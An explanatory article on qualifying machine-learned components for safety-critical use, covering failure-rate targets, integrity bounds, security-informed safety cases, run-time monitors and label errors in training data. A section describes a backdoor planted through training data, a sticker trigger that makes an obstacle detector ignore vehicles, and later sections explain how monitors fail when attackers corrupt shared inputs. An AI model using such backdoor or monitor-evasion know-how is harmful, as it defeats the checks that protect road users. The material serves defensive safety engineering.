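# Data Integrity and Trustworthy Execution in the Safety Qualification of AI Systems

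## Safety qualification, learned models and the machines that run them

Safety qualification is the process of showing, to a standard or a regulator, that a system or component is safe enough for a stated use. Certification is the formal approval that an authority may give afterwards. Airliners, car brakes, medical devices and factory robots all go through some version of qualification. The details differ by industry, but the maker generally has to list the ways the system could hurt someone, set a maximum acceptable rate for each, and produce evidence that the system will stay within those limits. Machine learning complicates this because a learned component's test results are valid evidence only if the data it learned from were sound and the layers of hardware and software that run it in the field compute what the engineers tested.

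### Hazards, failure rates and assurance levels

The method is clearest in passenger jets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses system safety assessments, a structured way to find the risks in an aircraft's design and show that its systems meet the safety requirements (Federal Register, 2024). The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts possible failures by the severity of their effects and assigns each class a permitted probability, averaged over all the hours that aircraft of that type will fly. DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software, assigns a letter to each class.

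| Level | Class of failure | Effect on people aboard | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 10⁻⁹ or less |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| C | Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| D | Minor | Discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |

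The letter is an assurance level, which sets how strict the evidence must be according to how bad a failure would be. Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, counts 71 objectives for level A software, 33 of which need a check by someone independent of the developer. For level C, it counts 62 objectives, 8 of which need an independent check.

The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing an overall accident goal among an aircraft's failure conditions. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident per ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together, and assumes that a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could cause deaths. Dividing 10⁻⁷ per hour equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

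Cars use the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A up to D. ISO 26262, the main car-safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), derives the level from how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises, and how well a driver or another road user could still avert the harm. Rates enter less directly. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They work through a case with illustrative numbers. The car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped half in the lane. The automated car meets this situation about once in 50 hours, always crashes if it does not react, and kills someone in one such crash out of ten. If the designers allow this scenario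 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, then

0.02 × p × 1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹,

and the system may fail to react in at most p = 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the encounters, or one in two million. ISO 26262 gives this demanding hazard only ASIL B, because its tables work from broad classes and never compute the rate.

Industrial machinery follows IEC 61508, whose four safety integrity levels (SIL) correspond to failure rates. In the table that Werling and colleagues reproduce, a SIL 4 function in continuous use may fail between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ times an hour, and a SIL 1 function up to 10⁻⁵ times.

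Rates this low defeat plain testing. To support a figure of one in two million, Werling and colleagues would need about two million encounters without a miss, which at one per 50 hours means a hundred million hours on the road. Engineers therefore build the evidence from parts. Suppose that a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser rangefinder) all watch for pedestrians, and that the car brakes when any two agree. In 1,000 trial encounters the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. A cautious reading of those counts puts their miss probabilities at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, and the chance that at least two miss together is

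p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the combination as a black box would take about 100,000 faultless stops to reach the same estimate. The reduction in testing depends on the sensors' misses being independent. To make joint misses less likely, Werling and colleagues train each sensor's network on its own dataset and check the training tools for errors.

This arithmetic is hard to apply to software because engineers have no broadly accepted way to measure how often a program will fail. Standards instead prescribe working methods, which become stricter at higher levels. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, give coding guidelines, automated source code analysis and deliberate fault injection as examples from ISO 26262. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control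 Systems*, compared car, aviation and military standards for the US road-safety agency and noted that DO-178C grades software only by the severity of a failure. She suggested using severity as the only measure wherever valid failure probabilities are missing. This would determine how strict to be with learned software, but not which methods to prescribe. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), machine learning has fitted the conventional aviation process up to level C in a few applications, such as recognising runway signs, but the usual checking methods are inadequate above that level.

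### What makes a learned component different

We use an invented obstacle detector in a vehicle as the example throughout. A camera behind the windscreen sends pictures to a small computer. A neural network on that computer marks any person, vehicle or object in the lane ahead, and a separate controller brakes if something is too close. The network has 25 million weights of one byte each, so it takes up 25 megabytes, or 200 million bits.

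A programmer who wrote such a detector by hand would turn each requirement into lines of code that a colleague could read and trace back to it. The network also runs on code, but that code is general. It multiplies pixel values by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the procedure. Everything specific to obstacles is in the weights. To train the network, a program feeds in a labelled picture, measures how far the output is from the label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for millions of pictures.

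The data therefore serve as part of the specification. Werling and colleagues use potholes to illustrate a gap in a conventional specification. If nobody has written down that the car should slow for them, following ISO 26262 will not expose the omission, because the standard takes the intended function as given. In a learned detector, the equivalent gap is a kind of image that nobody collected, and a wrong label is equivalent to a wrong requirement.

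Familiar checks are much less useful for learned models. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. Coverage testing, in which engineers confirm that their tests have exercised every part of a program, is almost uninformative, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test case can score 100 per cent. A trained model responds consistently to similar inputs, but engineers cannot expect it to be perfect. Werling and colleagues observe that a model required to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre, will fail somewhere if tested long enough, so it is more useful to ask how often it fails.

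Evaluating a learned model takes examples that played no part in the learning. Developers fit the weights on the training data and use separate validation data to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They hold back the test data until the end, then use them to calculate the performance figure that goes into the safety evidence. If a test example leaks into training, the figure looks better than it should.

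Inference is running the trained model on new input. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that regulators in Europe and the United States are starting with models whose weights stay fixed after training. The obstacle detector is one of these models.

A test figure also needs stated conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which the system is meant to work and for which its makers tested it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides it into parameters with permitted ranges, such as speed, and the relations among them, such as the tightest turn a car can make at a given speed. Experts can often write down the ranges, but the relations are much harder to state in advance, especially when they involve weather. Suppose the detector's domain is motorways without roadworks, by day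 or night, in dry weather and at up to 60 km/h. Its test results are then no evidence of how it would perform on a village street in the rain.

### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Security engineers distinguish three properties of data and systems. Integrity means nothing has altered or corrupted them, by accident or on purpose, since they were accepted. Availability means they are there when needed, and confidentiality means only authorized people can read them.

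Safety depends mainly on integrity and availability. The FAA counts both malfunction and loss of function as failure, which roughly correspond to a wrong answer and no answer. If a thief copies the detector's 25 megabytes of weights, the maker loses a trade secret, but the car brakes as before. The theft can still affect safety later, because someone who has the weights can take their time searching for images that fool the detector.

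A missing answer is usually easier to handle than a wrong one. When the detector stops working, the controller can detect the missing output and hand over to the driver or stop the car. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so availability matters more there and designers add backups. A detector with damaged weights, however, keeps producing output in the right format. The FAA calls a failure latent if nobody detects it when it occurs, and wants manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical. A monitor that shuts the detector down at any sign of error protects integrity but reduces availability, and a needless emergency stop on a motorway is itself a hazard.

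### Random faults, systematic mistakes and attacks

Such a needless stop can have very different causes. Werling and colleagues mention a software bug that follows an invalid memory reference, a flipped bit in the hardware, and a classification error in a learned component. An attacker could also cause it. Hazard analysis can initially treat these causes alike, but the evidence must account for their differences.

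Random hardware faults strike individual parts at unpredictable moments, yet across many parts they follow a probability distribution, as Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* explains. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual curve over a component's life. Weak parts fail early, a long period with a low and steady failure rate follows, and the rate climbs again as parts wear out. Engineers can model each stretch with a Weibull distribution, whose failure rate at time t is

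h(t) = (K/λ)(t/λ)^(K−1),

where λ sets the time scale. The rate falls when K is below 1, stays constant at K = 1 and rises when K is above 1. In the steady period, engineers can combine the rates of the components and compare the total with the limit for the assurance level.

A systematic fault has a definite cause, such as a wrong requirement, a coding error or a batch of mislabelled pictures. It is present in every vehicle of the series until someone changes the design or the process behind it. Duplication works well against random faults but doesn't protect against systematic ones, because a backup computer running the same software will fail along with the main one. The ordinary misses of a learned detector don't fit this category neatly, because they are also present in every copy but developers can only make them rarer. ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262, treats them as functional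 insufficiencies, separate from faults.

Deliberate attacks have no steady rate to measure. An attacker chooses the time, place and input, learns from failed attempts, and may reach a whole fleet at once. Estimates that multiply independent probabilities are of little use when an attacker works to make the failures coincide. The FAA's definition of external events covers bird strikes and lightning but not sabotage, and separate aviation documents deal with security.

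### The path from data to device

All of these causes can enter at many points in the life of the obstacle detector. Its developers first collect pictures from their own test cars and perhaps from suppliers or the internet. A dirty lens can spoil a month of recordings, and an outsider who supplies pictures can include some chosen to cause errors. People or programs then label each picture by drawing boxes around the obstacles. A tired worker may overlook a child at the roadside, and a dishonest one could label every lorry with a certain sticker as empty road. When the developers clean and divide the collection, they can accidentally put the same scene into both the training and the test data. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) defines a separate life cycle for datasets, from an analysis of what could go wrong with them to their maintenance.

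Developers train models on large computers with third-party libraries, and often start from weights that another organisation published. An error or an intruder could change the libraries, the settings, the starting weights or the finished model file.

That file is rarely in a form that suits the vehicle's computer, so it usually has to be converted. Scholz and colleagues divide the conversion into four steps: import into the chip maker's tools, quantisation (rounding the weights to coarser numbers, here one byte each), optimisation, and code generation for the chip. Each step can add a small error even when the tools work properly, and a tool that is faulty or has been tampered with could add a large one.

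The factory or a remote update installs the model in the vehicle, where it runs in an execution environment made up of hardware, an operating system, libraries and compiled code. The update may deliver the wrong version, or an attacker may substitute a different one. Each time the vehicle starts, its computer copies the model's weights, 200 million bits in all, into working memory, where a stray particle or an ageing chip can flip a bit.

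The detector also depends on operational data, namely the camera's images and settings such as its mounting angle. Other vehicle functions also use maps and satellite navigation. A knocked camera bracket, a false navigation signal or a pattern printed on the back of a van can mislead the system even when the model is unaltered. A defective processor can also get a multiplication wrong without raising an error. Van Eikema Hommes cites a US National Academy of Sciences study that found that software errors, intermittent hardware faults and electromagnetic disturbances may leave no physical evidence for investigators.

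## Why a loss of integrity undermines safety evidence

A figure such as "one miss in 10,000 pictures" describes how a specific model performs on a specific platform with a specific kind of input. It supports a claim about the vehicles on the road only if all three are the same as in the tests.

A definition from aviation shows where this condition enters. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from the fact that a model with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same input. For every possible input it is therefore either always right or always wrong, and its failure probability is the total frequency of the inputs it gets wrong:

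P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x),

where w(x) is 1 if the answer to input x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is the share of x among all the inputs that arrive in service. A corrupted weight or a faulty processor changes w(x), because inputs that the tested model handled correctly may now produce errors. Someone who puts a misleading object in front of the camera changes P(x). Either change can make the old figure wrong, even though the tests behind it were sound.

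### A bound on the risk

Let "integrity" mean here that the model, the platform and the kind of input are those that the engineers tested. A hazard, such as a failure to brake for an obstacle, can occur with integrity intact or after its loss:

P(hazard) = P(hazard given integrity) × P(integrity) + P(hazard given integrity lost) × P(integrity lost).

No probability exceeds one. Putting one in place of P(integrity) and of P(hazard given integrity lost) can only increase the right-hand side, so

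P(hazard) ≤ P(hazard given integrity) + P(integrity lost).

Good test results lower P(hazard given integrity) because the tests take place with integrity intact. They do not change P(integrity lost), which depends on events after or outside the tests, such as an update that installs the wrong file, a bit flip in memory or an object that an attacker plants by the road.

Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots taxiing towards a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows its learned component 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. If one aircraft in a thousand flies with a wrong or damaged model file, P(integrity lost) is 10⁻³, five times the allowance. The bound then cannot show that the system meets its target, even if the model never missed a sign in testing. Pai expects regulators to set such numerical targets for learned components, although they do not set them for conventional software.

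The bound is cautious because it assumes that every loss of integrity leads to the hazard, and many don't. For example, a flip in the last bit of a single weight will rarely change what the obstacle detector reports. Engineers may assume that the probability of the hazard after a loss of integrity is less than one, but they then need evidence about how the system behaves after corruption. For random hardware faults, they can get it by injecting faults at random and counting the failures. An attacker chooses an alteration because it works, so a probability of one is fair for deliberate corruption.

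### What a run of successful tests can support

Suppose that a detector's true failure probability is p. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p, engineers need enough passes that a detector as bad as p would manage such a run at most one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

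For p = 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 pictures without a failure. For p = 1 in 2 million, as in the BMW traffic-jam example, it is six million encounters. The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) therefore argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot support a figure that low. They also stress that the tests must be a random sample of real use, because otherwise the count is weak evidence of the failure rate in service.

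A malicious input breaks this sampling condition. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input, and an attacker can plant one through the training data. Suppose that the obstacle detector has learned to ignore any vehicle that carries a certain sticker, and that something resembling the sticker turns up by chance in one ordinary picture in a billion. The probability that 30,000 test pictures include at least one is

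1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵,

or 3 in 100,000. The engineers will almost certainly see a perfect run, and their conclusion about ordinary traffic will be correct, since the backdoor adds only 10⁻⁹ to the failure probability there. Then someone prints the sticker and puts it on a van parked in the lane. For the next car, the share of inputs with the trigger has gone from one in a billion to one. The car after that has the same weights and is likely to make the same mistake.

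A single failure probability can mislead even without an attacker. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, point out that a vision system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. Suppose it rains heavily for 1 per cent of driving time, and the detector misses one obstacle in 200 in heavy rain and one in 20,000 otherwise. The average miss rate is 0.01 × 0.005 + 0.99 × 0.00005, or almost exactly one in 10,000, but the detector is a hundred times worse in heavy rain, and someone who wants to cause a crash can wait for those conditions.

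Herd and colleagues divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and keep a separate estimate for each, with a measure of its uncertainty. The data come partly from shadow mode, in which the model runs in the vehicle without controlling anything. When they tried this on a detector of people, cars and bicycles, they found local weaknesses and gaps in the data that did not show in a pooled figure. The method would help much less against the sticker, because nobody would think of listing it as a situation and there would be hardly any examples to count until the attack begins.

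The rate of the attacks themselves is no easier to estimate. Ten years without an attack on the fleet would support a low rate only if the next ten years were similar, and conditions can change within hours if someone publishes the trigger. In a later article, also called *Security-Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016) add that protective measures weaken as attackers and their tools improve, which may shorten the service life of installed equipment.

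### Security-informed safety

If attacks have no usable rate, we need another kind of evidence about them. Robin Bloomfield and his colleagues at City University London and the consultancy Adelard have worked on this since the early 2010s. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) brings attackers into the safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper argues that safety systems are often not really separated from outside networks, and that they now contain the same commercial hardware and software as everything else. Safety engineers had often assumed that these systems were immune to malicious software because they were custom-built and isolated.

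As an example, Bloomfield and colleagues outline a safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. It starts from the claim that the deployed device does its job safely, and supports this with narrower claims: that someone has evaluated a specimen of the device and found it acceptable, that the supply chain delivers a device equivalent to that specimen, that the buyer configures it correctly and trains the users, and that the device can cope with later events. The claim of equivalence corresponds to the integrity condition in the bound. Bloomfield and colleagues call it tricky to justify when a digital system has undergone "small" changes. A learned model is an awkward case, because a new version with slightly different weights can look identical to the old one except in its answers.

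They then review the claims assuming that somebody is trying to defeat them. The hazards stay the same, but the likelihood that a hazard leads to an accident may change.

| Claim | What attackers add to it |
|---|---|
| The deployed device does its job | The case must state who might attack, with what resources, and which outside protections it relies on |
| The supply chain delivers an equivalent device | The wording stays the same, but the claim needs much closer scrutiny |
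| The configuration is correct | Independent checks, and limits on who can use the configuration tools |
| The developers have dealt with vulnerabilities | Development tools might insert malicious code or deliberately fail to report a finding |
| The device will remain acceptable | The argument must cover malicious events and attackers who grow more capable |

Confidentiality also matters to the safety case, because leaked details of the product or its development can help an attacker. But added security functions can make a system less safe by reducing its reliability or availability, and the developers may have to show that a failure in one of them cannot disable a critical function.

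For each claim, the analysts look for security controls that could support it. For the correct-configuration claim, these include separation of duties, minimal access rights and change control, all taken from a US government catalogue. The analysts also carry out an eight-step risk assessment. They first describe the system and the people who might threaten it, then analyse specific attack scenarios, focusing on those with large consequences, and finally review the defences and write a report. They also decide on the design-basis threats, which are the attacks the system must withstand. P(integrity lost) then becomes a judgement about stated attackers and defences. Reviewers can dispute this judgement, and the operator must revise it when the threats change.

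The equivalence requirement also applies to evidence that an attack works. In 2013 the security researcher Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to show how someone might take control of an airliner with an Android phone. According to Netkachova and Bloomfield, a proper analysis would have shown that the simulated use and environment were unrealistic and that the attack would not have worked on certified flight systems.

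Official and professional guidance has since taken up the approach. *Security-informed safety*, a web page from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), calls a safety case incomplete and unconvincing if it leaves out security. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), provides a framework for a joint safety and security argument, on the grounds that earlier guidance offered principles but little help with structure. The method makes it easier to notice when a safety case has failed to consider an attacker. Analysts cannot use it to estimate how likely an attack is, and the 2013 outline case does not measure how much protection the extra claims bring.

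### Monitors and safe fallback

Much of this effort would be unnecessary for the learned model if conventional engineering could contain it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue for treating learned components as untrusted black boxes that something outside them checks or guards while they run. The aim is "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". In terms of the bound, a guard reduces P(hazard given integrity lost), which the cautious version set to one:

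P(hazard) ≤ P(hazard given integrity) + P(integrity lost) × P(guard fails given integrity lost).

If the guard fails only once in a million demands regardless of what the model does, the added risk stays below one in a million even when integrity is certain to be lost. Nobody would then need to prove the integrity of 25 million weights.

The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on critical systems and to update control software while it ran. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, here the learned one, normally runs the system but has no safety guarantee. A safe controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, and a monitor controls when the system switches to it. The safe controller need not do everything the learned one can, as *Assuring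 Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises. On a delivery drone, for example, it might only have to land the drone.

The idea works especially well for a geofence, one of the examples that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss. The monitor compares the drone's position with the boundary of a permitted area and takes over if the drone gets too close. It needs a position, a map and a few lines of geometry, and it doesn't matter why the learned pilot was heading for the boundary.

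The monitor also has to act early enough. At 60 km/h a car covers 16.7 metres a second, and braking at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in about 23 metres. If the monitor and the brakes together take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 5 metres first, so the response must start while the obstacle is at least 28 metres away. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify, for each condition they monitor, the signal, how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline. It also lists ways monitors fail, including gaps in coverage, out-of-date information, wrong thresholds and interruptions of service.

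*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on a three-year aviation project, assesses run-time assurance as a way to reduce risk but still calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

### Safety nets

Engineers can use a different conventional safeguard when they can list every input and already know the right answer to each. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* applies it to ACAS X, a future system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. ACAS X takes its advice from a table that scores every possible manoeuvre in every situation. Even a heavily thinned version of the table needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, but a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. Engineers at the German Aerospace Center therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the tables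 of two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents.

The engineers ran every listed input through the networks, compared the results with the original table and stored the correct answer in a smaller table wherever the two disagreed. In operation, the program checks the smaller table first and uses the network's answer only if it finds no entry. A poor network makes the smaller table longer but doesn't make the combination less accurate.

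| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and stored corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per answer, ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both combinations fit into the memory of current avionics and agree with the original table on every listed input. However, those inputs are points on a grid. The program rounds a real situation to the nearest point, and the guarantee doesn't cover situations between points. The demonstration is also much smaller than the real task. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and each of its networks covers 53,792 grid points, whereas the full range of ACAS X conditions would give about 1.2 billion. The method is infeasible for camera images, because a greyscale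 picture of only 100 by 100 pixels has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values and no table of correct answers exists.

A safety net also does little to protect integrity. The stored corrections cover only the errors the networks made when the engineers checked them. If a weight changes later, the network may give bad advice at a point where the smaller table has no entry. If the other aircraft's reported position is false, the program gives advice suited to the false position. The method nearly eliminates P(hazard given integrity) on the grid but leaves P(integrity lost) unchanged, so it cannot support the claim that the model's integrity no longer matters.

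### When model and monitor fail together

An independent monitor is still the better answer, provided it really is independent. Suppose the car's monitor calculates the braking distance to every object the detector reports. If the detector misses the van with the sticker, the van is not on the monitor's list and the monitor detects no problem. Bloomfield and Rushby make the general point that a checker sharing the model's perception of the world gives no protection when that perception fails. The geofence avoids this because it needs only a position, although a false navigation signal could give both it and the learned pilot the wrong position.

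A printed sticker would not affect a monitor with its own radar, but the monitor would need to tell a stationary van from a road sign or a metal drain cover, or it would brake for all of them. This is hard to do without machine learning, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the monitor may need a learned model, different from the main one. If it does, the monitor's integrity needs the same proof that the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary for the main model.

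Engineers describe failures that strike two channels at once with a common-cause factor, β. Suppose that each channel fails with probability p when the system needs it, and that a fraction β of those failures has a cause that disables both. The remaining failures, with probability (1 − β)p in each channel, are independent, so

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and no common causes, both components fail together once in a million demands. With β = 0.1, meaning that one failure in ten has a shared cause, the common part of the joint failure probability is 0.0001 and the independent part is 0.00000081. Both then fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent. Shared causes also reduce the benefit of improving the components, because halving p now only halves the joint failure probability instead of cutting it to a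 quarter.

Testing the channels separately cannot reveal β, and testing them as a pair takes a very large number of trials. In 30,000 trials, a pair with β = 0.1 would fail about three times on average, so the engineers would probably notice. A pair with β = 0.01 still fails about eleven times as often as a pair whose channels fail independently, but it has a 72 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a joint failure. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore say that engineers cannot validate the independence of failures. This affects any argument that multiplies the error rates of separate sensors or models.

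According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), correlated and design-level faults are common in learned components. Designers therefore use different algorithms or different kinds of sensor instead of identical copies. Even different models can fail on the same inputs if they were trained on the same mislabelled pictures. A monitor that runs on the same processor as the model can stop when the model does, or be compromised by the same intruder.

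An attacker will look for such a shared cause. Netkachova and Bloomfield recount that the attackers who cut power to 80,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 also flooded the phone systems, so two services that would rarely fail together by accident failed on the same day. If a single action disables both channels, β is effectively one and the second channel adds nothing. The monitor's inputs are an obvious target. Earlier guarantees for run-time monitors assumed that errors in those inputs were absent or random, and *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) argues that deliberate corruption changes the failure "from a rate into a discontinuity".

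### Functions without a safe state

A monitor also needs something safe to switch to. For an aircraft in flight, that has to be another controller that can fly it. Some tasks have no simple alternative. If doctors rely on a learned model to find tumours they would otherwise miss, they will miss those tumours again when the model is shut down.

An attacker can exploit a system that stops as its normal safe response to a fault. Netkachova and Bloomfield observe that many railways and power plants stop when something goes wrong, which makes it relatively easy to put them out of service. An attacker might also choose where the system stops. Guidance from the University of York describes an automated vehicle in which false data reach the speed planner, which does not use machine learning. The vehicle could then drive into an obstacle that its lidar had detected, or brake in the middle of a junction.

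So a guard can replace proof of the model's integrity when the safety condition is simple, the guard has its own trustworthy inputs and computer, and the system has somewhere safe to go. A geofenced drone can come close to meeting these conditions if its position signal is sound. The obstacle detector does not, because no simpler system can reliably determine whether the lane ahead is clear. The geofence's code, map and position signal still need protection, but that is a far smaller job than protecting a large neural network and all the data used to build it.

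## Errors and deliberate poisoning in training data

No simpler system can replace the obstacle detector, so the case for its safety depends on the images and labels it was trained on. Most faults in such data are accidental, but they can make deliberate poisoning harder to detect, because a poisoned example can look exactly like an ordinary labelling mistake.

### Wrong and missing labels

Developers often assume that test labels are correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked the test labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. A program flagged likely errors by comparing the labels with a model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest collections. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with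 it. The workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors, which put the average error rate at 3.3 per cent or more. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 2,916 (5.8 per cent) of the 50,000 images usually used for testing had wrong labels.

That figure was a lower bound, because the workers never saw the images the program had passed. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 images and found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8 per cent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. When models were scored against the new labels, with any correct answer accepted, measured accuracy rose by up to 1.2 per cent for conventional classifiers and by 5 to 6 per cent for multimodal language models.

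Conventional classifiers may gain so little because they learn the labellers' habits along with the objects. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on the mislabelled images, larger networks beat smaller ones when scored against the original labels but lost to them when scored against the corrected ones. Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of models, but the smaller ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 if mislabelled images had been just 6 per cent more common. A developer who picks the model with the best test score may therefore be picking the one that best reproduces the labellers' mistakes.

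The obstacle detector needs a box around each object as well as a class, so there are more ways to get a label wrong. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four public datasets, two of which, KITTI and Cityscapes, show street scenes. At least 11 people judged the class of each object. The table gives the errors found as a share of the original boxes. The strict count covers only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear to nearly all the judges.

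| Dataset | Missing boxes, all objects | Missing boxes, strict count | Misplaced boxes, strict count | Wrong class, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |

The 57 per cent figure for KITTI overstates the original annotators' carelessness, because it includes areas they deliberately marked as "don't care". The strict columns are more relevant to braking, since they leave out most of the tiny, distant objects. An earlier study by largely the same researchers, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), covered only pedestrians in KITTI and found that at least 18 per cent of their labels were missing or inaccurate.

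RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 points out of 100 when Penquitt and colleagues scored it against the new labels. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 on the same pictures, probably because some of its supposed false alarms were real objects that now had a box. Much of RT-DETR's fall therefore reflects a change in labeling convention, since it had learned to ignore what KITTI's annotators ignored. If the same team leaves half-hidden pedestrians out of both the training and the test data, the detector learns to ignore them and scores higher for doing so, which makes the score weaker evidence of safety.

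Misplaced bounding boxes can be dangerous too. An engineer interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) warned that boxes drawn too small cause problems for collision avoidance. The interviewees blamed bad boxes on vague rules for half-hidden objects, tired annotators and unstable tools. They also said that on some projects nobody told the annotators about their errors, so the same mistakes recurred in each round.

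### A small error rate with a large effect

When the thing to be detected is rare, even a few wrong labels can distort the result. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared a model that screens retinal photographs for damage from diabetes with human graders on 736,083 images from a nationwide programme in China. The model found 36,401 of the images that the graders had marked as diseased and missed 9,339, a sensitivity of 79.6 per cent. An earlier version had reached 92.5 per cent in laboratory tests.

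Ophthalmologists then examined a sample of the disagreements without knowing who had given which answer. Of 880 supposed misses, 560 turned out to be healthy eyes. Of 2,710 supposed false alarms, 140 were diseased. Scaled up to all the disagreements, these rates remove about 5,940 images from the misses and turn about 2,990 false alarms into correct detections:

before: 36,401 / (36,401 + 9,339) = 79.6%

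after: 39,391 / (39,391 + 3,396) = 92.1%

The wrong labels affected only an estimated 1.2 per cent of the images, but they lowered the measured sensitivity by 12.5 points because only about 6 per cent of the images were labelled "diseased".

The correction is itself biased. Wang and colleagues rechecked only cases in which the model and the graders disagreed, so every change favoured the model. They did not recheck the 632,457 images that both had called healthy. If one in 200 of those were diseased, the model would have missed another 3,162 cases and its sensitivity would be about 86 per cent.

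A second opinion on the same image also has limits. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* covers 44 studies of models that look for infections at the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the label came from a clinician reading the same X-ray the model saw, or its source could not be determined. When the label comes from the same X-ray, an infection that doesn't show on it is missing from both the label and the model's answer, so the miss is marked as correct. Removing doubtful cases can cause a different problem. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 27 of 50 images were unambiguous under a new set of radiologists' labels, and 21 of those 27 were in one class. The AI model scored 77.8 per cent on the 27 images, the same score it would have got by always choosing the more common class.

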